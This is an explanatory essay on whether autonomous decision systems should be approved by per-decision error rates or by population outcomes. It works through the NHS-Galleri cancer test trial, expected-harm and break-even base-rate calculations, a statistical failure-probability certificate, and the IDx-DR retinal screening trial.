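# Per-Decision Error Rates and Population Outcomes as Standards for Approving Autonomous Decision Systems

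## Two ways to judge a system that makes decisions

An autonomous decision system is software, or a machine controlled by software, that decides cases without waiting for a person. Such systems check photographs of the retina for signs of disease, drive taxis, take down posts and select targets for armed forces. Before a system goes into use, someone has to decide that it is good enough, such as a medical regulator, a transport ministry, a platform's managers or a military lawyer. They can judge it by how often it gets a single decision wrong, or by whether the people exposed to it end up better or worse off than they would have been without it. The two standards often lead to the same conclusion, but not always, as a recent trial of a cancer test shows.

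### The Galleri blood test

Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, is a blood test for people aged 50 and over. It detects chemical patterns typical of cancer in loose DNA from the blood, according to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The result is either "cancer signal detected" or no signal. A doctor has to follow up a positive result, so the test is not fully autonomous, but a negative result is normally followed only by routine screening.

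The National Health Service in England ran a trial of it with more than 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77, who gave three blood samples over two years, according to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri. Volunteers were randomly assigned to receive either standard screening plus the test or standard screening alone.

Judged one decision at a time, the test did well on false alarms. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* reports that 99.55% of people without cancer got a negative result, 0.91% of everyone tested got a positive one, and 52.0% of those with a positive result turned out to have cancer. The test would easily pass an approval rule that allowed false alarms in up to 1% of healthy people. The same figures imply that about 1.5% of all results were wrong. A laboratory that gave everyone a negative result would have been wrong about equally often, because about 1.5% of the people tested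 had cancer. The test would fail a rule on misses, since only 30.7% of the people with cancer got a positive result.

The trial's main goal was to reduce the number of participants diagnosed late, at stage 3 or 4, across a group of 12 cancer types. It did not meet that goal. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the rate of late-stage diagnoses in the test group was 1.03 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. However, stage 4 diagnoses alone fell by 14%, and diagnoses at stages 1 and 2 rose by 16%, according to NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?*. The researchers suspect that a rise in stage 3 diagnoses cancelled the fall in stage 4. Galleri therefore met a standard for false alarms but did not achieve the outcome its researchers had chosen in advance, though this does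 not prove that it harms people.

### The two standards

A per-decision standard is a rule for approving a system based on how often its individual decisions are wrong in a test. For example, the rule might allow a system that reads medical scans to raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy scans in a collection where doctors already know every diagnosis.

A population-outcome standard is an approval rule based on the total harm or benefit among everyone exposed to the system, compared with what would happen without it. Without the system, nobody may do the job, as with cancers that have no screening programme. If people would do the job instead, the comparison is with the human benchmark, which is the error or accident rate of people doing the same task in comparable conditions.

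Medical researchers have long distinguished between the two standards. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* repeats a strict version of the outcome standard, under which doctors should not routinely use a test that fails to improve patients' health, however accurate it is. Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, explain that even a test that is 99% accurate may not help patients if no effective treatment exists. They also examined how often reviews of medical tests describe what errors mean for patients. Of the 33 reviews that described the care around a test, eight explained what happens to people whom the test misses, and nine explained what happens to people whom it wrongly flags.

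Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, contrast "positive risk balance", a population-outcome standard that compares driverless cars with human drivers, with "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition in the industry's main safety standards. Under the second, engineers usually list hazards and reduce each one until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. This resembles a per-decision standard because it concerns particular behaviours, which can be dangerous even in a car whose total risk is low, but it relies on a judgement about risk rather than a count of errors.

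### Four results and the rates that come from them

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a tumour is present or whether a post is forbidden, flags a case when its answer is yes. Each decision has one of four results.

| | The thing sought is present | The thing sought is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the case | true positive | false positive (a false alarm) |
| The system passes the case | false negative (a miss) | true negative |

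Five further terms describe how these results occur across many decisions.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. People who work in content moderation call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone.
- The base rate is the share of true cases among everything the system judges. Doctors call it prevalence.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Its medical name is positive predictive value.
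- The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. Most systems first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of disease, and the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering it catches more true cases and raises more false alarms.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both concern positive results and true cases. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates this confusion with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of men with prostate cancer test positive. The share of men with positive results who have cancer also depends on the test's specificity and the base rate, so the 86% figure alone doesn't show that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer.

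This difference matters for approval because a rate measured in one place may not hold in another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are generally stable for a given test, while precision changes with the base rate. A developer therefore has some justification for measuring sensitivity and specificity in one place and quoting them in another, but none for doing the same with precision.

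All of these rates require someone to find out the truth about each case. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removed posts and user appeals record what an online platform's system did, but only human judgement on a sample of posts can show how often it was right.

### The expected-harm formula

One formula connects error rates to outcomes. Let N be the number of decisions and b the base rate.

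Expected harm = N × [b × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm]

The first product inside the brackets covers misses. It multiplies the share of decisions that concern true cases (b), the share of those cases that the system misses (1 − sensitivity), and the damage each miss does. The second product does the same for false alarms among the non-cases. The formula assigns no damage to correct decisions. N is exposure, or how much people use the system, measured in decisions, patients, messages or miles.

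A per-decision standard sets limits on the sensitivity and specificity in this formula. A population-outcome standard compares the whole sum for the system with the sum for the alternative. Only the population-outcome standard uses the base rate, the costs and the exposure, which a laboratory test of the system does not provide.

In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) calls the same quantity, averaged per decision, the expected cost. Ferrer remarks that it appears in every textbook on statistical learning, yet machine-learning researchers rarely use it. One practical advantage is that an evaluator can combine error rates from existing test data with the base rate that users expect to meet, without collecting a new set of cases in the right proportions.

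People have to set the costs. Usually they only need to agree on the error-cost ratio, which is how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. Anyone who quotes a plain error rate has chosen a ratio of one, perhaps unintentionally, because the formula reduces to the overall error rate when both costs equal one. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) criticize that choice using the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They argue that accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, is meaningful only when the two errors cost about the same, the base rate is stable and people agree on the trade-off. Yet when they used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the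 most common measure at the two that are not about health.

### A worked example

Suppose a system makes one million decisions with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A false alarm does one unit of harm, and a miss does 20.

The developers test the system in a specialist clinic, where 10% of the patients have the disease. A health service then uses the system to screen the general public, where 0.1% of people have the disease. This difference between the base rates in testing and in use is a base-rate shift.

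| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 10,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 45,000 | 49,950 |
| Harm from misses | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm from false alarms | 45,000 | 49,950 |
| Total harm with the system | 245,000 | 51,950 |
| Total harm with no system | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Overall error rate | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 67% | under 2% |

The system removes nearly 90% of the harm in the clinic but multiplies the harm by 2.6 among the general public, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. There are few cases to catch among the public, and slightly more healthy people to alarm falsely than in the clinic.

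The overall error rate does not show this. It averages the 10% error rate on true cases and the 5% error rate on non-cases, so it falls towards 5% as true cases become rarer. An approver who looked only at that number would think the system had improved slightly. Precision, however, falls sharply, from two in three flagged patients being ill in the clinic to fewer than one in fifty flagged people in the general public.

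Ferrer compares each system with whichever fixed decision, clearing everyone or flagging everyone, produces the lower total loss, and advises discarding a system whose loss is higher. In the clinic, flagging all one million people would produce a loss of 900,000 units, far less than clearing them all, but the system's loss is lower still, at 245,000. In the general public, clearing everyone is the better fixed decision, and it produces a lower loss than the system does.

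The example holds sensitivity and specificity constant while the base rate falls a hundredfold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, state that this requires people with the disease to look the same to the system in both places, and people without it to do so too. They consider this realistic in many clinical settings. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* casts more doubt on it. A test developed on hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice, where the disease is rarer and the cases are different. This change partly corrects the problem in the example but does not necessarily remove it. If sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 98%, the harm among the general public would be 23,980 units, still more than 20,000.

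### The break-even base rate

Somewhere between 10% and 0.1% the system stops being worth having. To find the point, compare what it prevents with what it causes. Relative to doing nothing, it prevents the harm of every case it catches, and it causes the harm of every false alarm. The misses it makes would have happened anyway, so they cancel. At break-even the two amounts are equal:

b × sensitivity × cost of a miss = (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

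With the numbers of the example:

b × 0.90 × 20 = (1 − b) × 0.05

18b = 0.05 − 0.05b

b = 0.05 ÷ 18.05 = 0.00277

The break-even base rate is about 0.28%, or one true case in 361. Below that rate, the system does more harm than leaving everyone alone.

The result depends heavily on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, the one input that nobody can measure in a test. The break-even rate rises to 1.1% if a miss is only five times as bad, and falls to 0.06% if it is a hundred times as bad. Two approvers with identical test data can reach opposite decisions because they disagree about this number.

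When a system looks for something rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more true cases. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.5% would lower the break-even rate from 0.28% to 0.03%, while perfect sensitivity would lower it only to 0.25%.

The same condition is simpler to state as a minimum precision. At break-even, there are 20 false alarms for each true case caught, so precision is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The system's precision is well above this minimum in the clinic, at 67%, but below it among the general public, at 1.8%.

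Operators can also respond by raising the threshold, which gives up some true cases to avoid many false alarms. Ferrer notes that a well-chosen threshold never leaves a system worse than the best fixed decision, and medical statisticians have a measure called net benefit for choosing one. But operators need to know that conditions have changed. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls it brittle to pick a single best system for one set of costs and one base rate, because that system may no longer be even acceptable if either changes.

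### What the formula leaves out

Galleri is a useful check on the formula. Its precision in the trial was 52%, so the formula implies that it should do more good than harm if a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm, which hardly anyone would dispute for cancer. Yet late-stage diagnoses did not fall. The formula assumes that each case caught avoids the full harm of a miss, but patients do not always get that benefit. Some of the cancers that the first blood test found had probably been growing for years and were already at a late stage. It is also unknown whether all the cancers that Galleri found would ever have mattered to the patient, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026).

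Six things are missing from the formula, and any of them can separate a good error rate from a good outcome.

- Errors of the same kind differ in severity, while the formula has one cost for every miss and one for every false alarm: missing a fast-growing tumour is worse than missing a slow one.
- Errors can occur together, as when several robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco, a stranding that Koopman and Widen mention and that observers put down to a concert overloading the phone network.
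- A new system can change how often anyone makes the decision at all; Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than any car.
- People react to the system, and a patient with an all-clear may put off seeing a doctor about a new symptom.
- Later steps in the process, such as a second scan, a human reviewer or a treatment, can repair an error or waste a correct decision.
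- A total does not record who bears the harm, and Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths while doubling the deaths of pedestrians.

Some of these could become terms in a longer formula. Someone would still have to estimate each term, and for most of them the only good evidence comes from watching the system in use.

### Approval before use and monitoring after it

Approval is a single decision based on the evidence available at the time. Monitoring is a continuing check on a system already in use, and it matters only if someone has the power to change or withdraw the system. Error rates are easier to obtain before approval than outcomes are. A developer can measure sensitivity and specificity on stored cases in weeks, before the system has affected anyone. Measuring outcomes takes longer and requires comparing people the system has affected with a similar group without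 it.

The Galleri trial illustrates how long measuring outcomes can take. Its public register entry, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), dates from September 2021, and the first full results came out in May 2026. The researchers are now adding 12 months of data and will look at deaths from cancer in a few years. Meanwhile, GRAIL has sold the test in the United States since 2021.

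The wait has several causes. Deaths and late-stage disease take years to appear. Serious harms are rare, so a study has to be very large to detect a difference. Proving a very small failure rate by testing is difficult for the same reason. Effects on habits, such as people no longer taking the bus, show up only once many people use a system, and by then it may be hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use it.

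In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that money also discourages trials, because companies can earn revenue and attract investors once a device is cleared, while a trial is expensive and may go badly. They searched for trials of every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was something patients would feel, such as survival or serious illness. The count probably misses some studies, because it depends on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries and on automated searches, but even several times as many would be a small share of the devices.

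Monitoring can make up for part of this. Koopman and Widen compare two vehicle safety standards on this point. Under ISO 21448, a vehicle can be improved later but is presumed to be acceptably safe at release. UL 4600 allows for remaining doubt at release and requires the maker to track safety indicators in the field and act on them.

For a system like the one in the worked example, the easiest number to track is the share of cases it flags, because this doesn't require knowing the truth about any case. That share would drop from 13.5% in the clinic to 5.1% among the general public, which would clearly indicate a base-rate shift. The share is much less informative near the break-even point, where the system would flag 5.2% of cases. An error of 0.2 percentage points in its estimated specificity would hide the difference between 5.2% and 5.1%. Following up the flagged cases works better because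 it measures precision directly, but finding misses also requires checking a sample of the cases the system passed.

An approver may have to decide before any of this evidence comes in. On September 23, 2026, a panel of outside experts advised the FDA on Galleri. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that all ten voting members considered the test safe, but only six considered it effective. Seven said it does more good than harm, two said it doesn't, and one abstained. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel had no data on deaths, which would have taken years of follow-up. "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one," said Victor van Berkel, a doctor on the panel. The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice. GRAIL's chief executive expects approval in early 2027,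 according to MedTech Dive. That would be well before the English researchers can say whether the test saves lives.

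## A proposal to certify systems by failure probability

A regulator who must decide before any outcome data exist can still test the system. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose issuing a formal certificate based on the test results. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers of high-risk systems to show that the risk is acceptable, but set no numerical limit and no method for measuring the risk. They model their proposal on civil aviation, which has used numerical limits on failure for decades.

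### The two-stage certificate

In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and defines the input domain, the range of variation within which the system must keep giving the right answer. For a car's camera, the domain might cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl say that engineers cannot make these choices alone. They compare the failure probability to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen at legal speeds.

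In the second stage, the developer uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The true rate should exceed this bound only with a small probability that the tester states in advance. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. The tools need the system's answers and its confidence in each possible answer, but no access to its internal workings. The developer has to repeat the test after materially changing the system or the conditions in which people use it.

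### How RoMA and gRoMA work

RoMA estimates how often small random changes to one input lead to a confident wrong answer. Levy and Katz (2021) developed this four-step method for networks that classify images.

1. Take one picture and make, say, 1,000 copies, each with small random changes.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label.
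3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a chosen confidence, such as 60%. That share is the estimated failure probability.

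In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 copies of a picture. The highest confidence in a wrong label averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They put the 60% mark at 1.74 standard deviations above the average. About 4.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the picture's robustness score was 95.9%.

When failures are this common, a tester could simply count them. The bell curve is meant for rare failures, which might not occur even once in the sample. Levy and Katz consider counting infeasible for these because it takes too many samples.

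gRoMA extends the method from one picture to a whole category, such as airplanes. The tester draws a set of pictures from the category, discards those that the network already gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of error, because it limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average.

### Results so far

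Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried the tool on 100 pictures from each of ten categories. Average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test pictures. gRoMA excludes such pictures, although someone using the network would encounter those errors too.

The margin of error was also 5 percentage points, so the upper bound on failures for airplanes was about 5.1%, although the estimate was 0.09%. Even that bound depends on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs limits between which every score must lie. The researchers assumed narrow limits based on the spread of the scores they had observed, and reported a chance below 0.16% that the average was at least 5 points too high. With the only certain limits, 0% and 100%, the inequality shows only that this chance is at most 61% for a sample of 100 pictures.

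Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran a better check in *Towards Robust LLMs*, comparing RoMA's estimates with the true failure rates of six small networks, which a slower method could calculate exactly. The estimates were all within one percentage point of the true rates. But these networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs, so an error of one point mattered little. The same error would be ten million times a limit of one in a billion.

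The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is the weakest part of the method. Levy and Katz found that fewer than 13% of 10,000 pictures produced normally distributed scores at first. After rescaling, RoMA returned a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. Passing the normality test is also weak evidence about very rare failures. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 seldom contains anything beyond four, so the tester has no data from the part of the curve that determines whether the system passes.

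Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an automatic emergency braking system. They adopt a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car encounters it. They describe how a developer would run the tools but give no measurements, and they leave a trial on a deployed system to future work.

### How much testing a small probability needs

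There is a simpler way to obtain an upper bound, which needs no bell curve. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below one in a thousand.

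| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support the one-in-a-thousand limit. The system must also fail far less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. A system with a tenth of the allowed failure rate still has about a one-in-four chance of failing a test that permits no failures.

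Computers can run many trials at once, so finding the cases is often a bigger problem than time. To show a failure probability of one in a million, the tester needs three million independent examples with known correct answers, and a thousand altered copies of one street scene count as only one. The mixture of inputs must also resemble real use, or the test will measure the wrong probability. This is because software normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains.

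Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples at these levels. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use it to calculate in advance the sample needed for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure. If failures can be all or nothing on each input, the figure is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73 years at a billion samples a second. The failure-free method needs about 4.6 billion trials for the same limit and confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and could lead a regulator to reject systems that are safe enough.

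### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The limit in the braking example is a rate per hour, but RoMA and gRoMA estimate a rate per input. Safety engineers distinguish between the two. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and gives each level two targets.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
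|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand target applies to systems that rarely have to act, such as emergency shutdown valves, and the hourly target covers systems that act more often or all the time. The IEC, which publishes the standard, sets the boundary at one demand a year, with a further condition about how often staff test the system.

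Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that engineers want to know how likely a shutdown valve is to be broken when it is needed, because it can be broken for months without hurting anyone. For a system in constant use, engineers want to know how often it fails, because an accident may directly follow a failure.

Converting one rate into the other requires the number of demands:

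failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

Suppose a valve fails on one demand in a thousand. In a plant that needs it once every ten years, it will fail about once in 10,000 years, while in a plant that needs it every day, it will fail about once in 1,000 days. The second plant is far more dangerous, even though the valve is equally reliable in both.

The difference is even larger for a camera. At 30 pictures a second, a car processes 108,000 pictures an hour. A network that failed independently on one picture in a billion would fail about once in 9,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours. Real braking systems can tolerate some missed detections, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one picture may detect the same person in the next. But failures can also persist from picture to picture, so the tester would have to know how they cluster before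 converting the rate per picture to a rate per hour. Levy and Perl compare the rate per input with the hourly limit without converting it.

Even the per-demand column is an imperfect precedent for AI. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that the column concerns how likely a system is to be unavailable when needed, but a neural network can give a wrong answer while working normally.

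### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets stricter limits for worse failures. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁵ for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

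Levy and Perl describe the first of these limits as the result of decades of expert deliberation, but it looks rougher in the FAA's own history. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore limited all such faults together to one in ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

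Aviation's limit on a single failure therefore came from a population outcome, the accident rate. A regulator of braking systems could likewise derive a limit from the number of pedestrians hit by cars, instead of copying aviation's number.

Aircraft makers calculate whether a design meets this limit from the failure rates of its parts and the backups between them, so they don't have to fly three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate it. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. For complex software, it looks at how developers specify, build and check the system. It warns that meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Backups are harder to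 arrange for neural networks because two networks trained on similar pictures may fail on the same ones, in which case multiplying their failure rates would not give the rate at which both fail.

### The case for the certificate and its limits

The certificate keeps the main advantage of a per-decision standard, since a developer can earn it before exposing anyone to the system. An outside body can repeat the test with the same limit and input domain, and a worse result would invalidate the certificate. A file describing the company's procedures cannot be checked this way. The certificate also makes clear that the authority is responsible for the limit and the developer for meeting it, so most of the responsibility no longer falls on users and human supervisors, who tend to trust machines too readily. None of these advantages depends on RoMA. A regulator could set a limit of one in a thousand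 and check it with 3,000 well-chosen independent cases.

The bound covers only the kinds of input that the tester sampled, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl accept that it no longer holds if conditions change materially, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. When scores don't fit a bell curve, they propose redefining the input domain until the scores fit. For language models, they suggest testing replacement words with similar meanings instead of typing errors. But people will still make typing errors, and the domain should reflect what users do, even if the scores then don't fit a bell curve.

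Like the expected-harm formula, a single failure rate treats all failures of one kind as equally bad. Under Levy and Katz's proposal, a regulator could partly correct for this by demanding a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs. But the braking test would count a missed pedestrian far down the road the same as one directly in front of the car. It also starts only from pictures in which the network correctly detected a pedestrian, so it would not measure how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

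Like other per-decision standards, the certificate leaves out exposure. At 300 hours of driving a year, a million cars that just met the limit of one failure in a billion hours would have about one failure every three years. A hundred million such cars would have 30 a year. The certificate also leaves out the place of use. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, note that the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. They want developers to argue for the safety of the whole system in the place where it will work, with classification errors as one part of the evidence. They admit that their approach is not precise about how much evidence is enough. A numerical limit would help with that.

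A strict limit can also block a system that would save lives. Suppose drivers fail to brake for 1,000 pedestrians, and an automatic system would stop the car in time for 990 of them. The system would fail in 1% of these emergencies, so it could not meet a limit of one failure in a billion demands. If it caused no new accidents, rejecting it would allow 990 collisions that it would have prevented.

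## The first autonomous diagnostic device and how medical AI is approved

The FDA already approves medical AI on measured error rates, with limits far looser than one in a billion. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. This was the first AI device in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. The FDA relied on a trial that measured sensitivity and specificity, but not whether screening saved people's sight, which is its purpose.

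### What the device does

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It usually causes no symptoms until a late stage, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule. IDx, a company in Iowa, therefore built its device for ordinary doctors' offices, which these patients visit anyway.

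A staff member with four hours' training photographs each retina twice. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and prompts the operator to retake them if they aren't. Separate detectors then pick out particular signs of disease, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and a final algorithm combines their outputs into one result. The doctor receives either a positive result with advice to refer the patient to an eye specialist or a negative one with advice to test again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. A positive result means the patient has either more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina.

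### The trial

In 2017, researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Office staff took pictures for IDx-DR, and then a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional ones. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographer's pictures by majority vote, without seeing the device's results. An outside contractor kept the software locked so that the company could not change it during the trial.

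In the end, 819 people had both a result from IDx-DR and a complete expert grading.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The figures people usually quote, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model's specificity estimate is higher because it corrects for how the researchers recruited some participants.

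Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more cases to measure sensitivity. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 participants and 101 of the 198 cases. About 32% of them had the disease, compared with 19% of the other participants. The researchers did not adjust the sensitivity estimate for this because they wanted more severe cases in the sample. Severe cases are probably easier to detect, since IDx-DR flagged 47 of the 51 people whose disease threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Its sensitivity among ordinary patients could therefore be somewhat lower than 87%, although blood sugar had no statistically significant effect on sensitivity in the trial.

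IDx paid for the trial. Michael Abràmoff, who led it, was a shareholder, director and employee of the company.

### How strict the pass marks were

Abràmoff and colleagues give the pass marks as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and IDx-DR exceeded both. The formal statistical test was easier, since it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which excludes 75% but includes values below 85%. The certificate that Levy and Perl propose would require the whole margin of error to meet the limit, so IDx-DR would have failed an 85% sensitivity limit with the same data.

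Missing results could also have changed the outcome. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete expert grading. The researchers recalculated the results as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them. Specificity stayed high, at 89.8%, but sensitivity fell to 80.7%. That is below 85%, though still enough to pass the formal test. Another 33 people had pictures too poor for the device to judge, and ten of them had the disease.

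The choice of reference standard matters as much as the pass mark. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, where experts graded the same pictures as the software. In the trial, the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, in better pictures. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a later version that uses a cheaper handheld camera. Its sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when experts graded the handheld camera's own pictures and 79.6% when they graded wider pictures. A regulator who sets a limit on errors therefore also has to specify how testers will establish the correct answer.

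In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists often missed the disease when examining patients, with sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Even the worst-case figure for IDx-DR is higher than all three, though the comparison is rough because those studies involved other patients.

### What a positive result means

IDx-DR flagged 238 people in the trial, of whom 173 had the disease, so its precision was 73%. The base rate in the trial was 24%. If the base rate were 5% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 1,000 patients would include 50 cases. The device would flag 44 of them, along with 99 people who did not need a referral, so its precision would be about 30%. The base rate could fall like this once a screening programme has found most of the existing cases.

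A precision of 30% may still be acceptable here. Someone with a false alarm makes an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist, who corrects the mistake before any treatment starts. Someone whose case is missed should be tested again a year later, but the disease may have progressed by then. At a 5% base rate, the device causes between two and three unnecessary visits for each case it catches, which most people would accept to save someone's sight. But patients only benefit if they see the specialist and receive treatment.

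### A model of vision loss

Vision loss from diabetes takes years to develop, and no study had yet followed screened patients long enough to measure it. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) estimated it with a computer model called CAREVL. The model simulates patients moving from healthy eyes through two stages of retinopathy to vision loss, with a set probability for each step. Treatment lowers the probability of getting worse.

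After five years, 1,637 of every 100,000 patients have lost vision if nobody screens them. The number is 1,625 if doctors refer everyone to an eye specialist for screening, and 1,535 if doctors use IDx-DR. The difference between the two kinds of screening is 90 people per 100,000, or 27,000 among 30 million Americans with diabetes.

Most of the difference comes from how many patients turn up.

| Input | AI screening | Screening by a specialist |
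|---|---|---|
| Patient accepts screening | 95% | 20% |
| Screening detects the disease | 87% | 33% |
| Patient attends follow-up after a positive result | 75% | 29% |
| All three happen | 62% | 2% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Convenience affects the result more than accuracy does in this model. If specialists detected the disease as reliably as IDx-DR does, the 2% would rise only to 5%, because so few patients attend.

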